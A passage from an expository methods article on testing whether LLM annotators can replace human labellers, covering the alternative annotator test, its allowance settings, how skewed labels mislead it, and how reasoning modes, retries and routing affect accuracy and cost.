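The model can win without being closer more often, because the test includes an allowance for its lower cost. The model does at least as well as Ana on 92% of posts, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 96%, with ties counted for both. With an allowance of 0.1, the model wins if its share is significantly above 86%, which is Ana's share minus 0.1. Its p-value of 0.043 would be low enough in a single test, but the correction for three related tests requires at most 0.027, so the model does not beat Ana. It does beat the other two people, which meets Calderon and colleagues' criterion that replacement is justified when a model beats at least half.

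The allowance can decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost more. With no allowance, the model in the example would not beat any of the annotators. In their data, all the models they examined failed on every dataset but one when the allowance was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. Users should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

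Skewed labels can also produce a misleading pass. In one set of summary ratings, 89% of the consistency scores were 5, so a model that always answered 5 would tie on most items and pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. They also prove that a model that always gives the majority label does at least as well as every person left out. A model can therefore pass by reproducing the majority view, even if it cannot recognize disputed items.

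Comparing a model with individual annotators is also hard when each one labels only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), each of the 288 annotators rated ten pairs, which was too few to tell whether the model beat any particular annotator. The paper reported only how often the model did at least as well as the held-out annotator.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same people to label every item. Its version of the test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how well the panel agrees before and after. The model passes only if the data rule out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement as large as the allowance (10% by default). A model can therefore fail even when measured agreement stays the same or rises, if the result is too uncertain. About 100 items are often enough.

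One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the 201 model-dataset combinations with step-by-step prompts, and in 47% with each model's best prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every text model passed on restaurant reviews, while none passed on a loneliness dataset where people agreed almost perfectly.

Passing the test means little when the human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it sometimes passed when agreement was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, a level that Mao's annotators did not reach. Even then, the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people, and a model can pass while matching one group of annotators poorly. On a set of safety ratings, four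 models passed against all annotators together, but only one passed against each of 13 demographic groups separately.

Neither study found a consistent benefit from prompting models to reason. Step-by-step prompts made results worse in 45% of Calderon and colleagues' comparisons, while four worked examples helped nearly every model. In Omar and colleagues' tests, direct prompts passed slightly more often than step-by-step prompts (37% against 35%), and more reasoning effort had mixed effects. Neither study compares a reasoning-trained model with the non-reasoning version of the same model.

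### Unreadable answers, repeated runs and cost

Suppose a direct model labels 910 of 1,000 items correctly and every answer is readable. A reasoning model labels 900 correctly and 60 wrongly, and gives no readable label for the other 40. The reasoning model's accuracy is 93.8% if the unreadable answers are excluded, which is higher than the direct model's 91.0%, but only 90.0% if they count as errors. They should count as errors if the user would receive those 40 items without a label.

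A user who plans to retry failed answers should test the models with retries. If a retry produces 37 correct labels out of 40, the reasoning model reaches 93.7%, but the retries add to its cost. All models also need the same extraction rules. *LLMAdBench*, for example, applied the same parsing and scoring to every system.

Repeated runs show how much of the difference between models is random. Even at temperature zero, Mao's judge gave the same label on only 93% to 97% of items when run again. Averaging three runs of each model makes the comparison steadier. But treating three runs on 200 items as 600 independent items in McNemar's test would make the p-value far too small.

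The user also needs to measure cost on the sample, because settings with similar names can produce very different amounts of reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that some providers offer a token limit, others effort levels and others a simple switch. It found large differences in the number of reasoning tokens billed.

The cost per correct label is the total bill divided by the number of correct labels. If the direct model in the example costs $1 and the reasoning model with retries costs $10, these averages are about 0.11 and 1.07 cents. However, the reasoning model adds only 27 correct labels for the extra $9, so each additional one costs 33 cents. That is worth paying if a wrong label costs a dollar, but not if it costs ten cents.

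### Using reasoning only on hard items

A user can use a router to decide, for each item, whether the model should generate a reasoning trace. Zhang and colleagues, whose router for the two Llama judges is described above, also trained routers to turn thinking on or off in Qwen3 judges. The router takes a numerical summary of the question and both answers as input. On pairs similar to its training data, it matched the accuracy of always thinking with about half the compute.

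On new benchmarks, how much compute selective thinking saved depended on how much compute thinking required. When allowed four times the compute of answering directly, the 4-billion-parameter judge came within a point of the accuracy it reached by thinking on every item. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge fell six points short, because thinking took so much more compute that it could be used on few items within that limit.

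The routers learned from 40,000 labelled pairs, far more than most annotation projects have. A router can also overspend when the material changes. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, thinking cost 3.4 times as much as a direct answer on one dataset and 11.2 times as much on another.

In *When Should LLMs Reason?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no router training. The model begins an ordinary reply, and the method measures its uncertainty about each of the first 64 tokens. The method then prompts the model to reason step by step if uncertainty falls steadily, prompts it to answer directly if uncertainty rises, and lets it reply normally in unclear cases.

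Across seven models and 15 benchmarks, Xia and colleagues report token savings of 16% to 55% compared with always reasoning step by step. The clearest results come from choosing one mode for a whole dataset. On four ordinary models, this saved 37% to 55% of tokens and lost less than one point of accuracy. On the distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it used slightly more tokens than always reasoning step by step.

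The study's highest accuracy figures cannot be achieved in practice because they come from generating a direct answer as well and using the true label to choose between the two answers. This added 1.7 to 4.9 points. A selection rule that did not use the true label recovered at most 15% of that gain and lowered accuracy on one model.

Zhang and colleagues tested routing on pairwise judging, and Xia and colleagues tested it on question answering, mathematics and logic, but neither group tested it on sorting texts into categories. A labeller could try a simpler rule, which is to run the direct mode on everything and send only the items with scores near the threshold to the reasoning mode. If that is 20% of items and reasoning costs ten times as much as a direct answer, the total is three times the cost of using the direct mode alone, compared with ten times for reasoning about everything. The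 labeller can include this rule in the test, with its cut-offs chosen on the fitting half, and can also include the average of both modes' scores. The rule cannot correct items that the direct mode labels wrongly with high confidence, because they never reach the reasoning mode.
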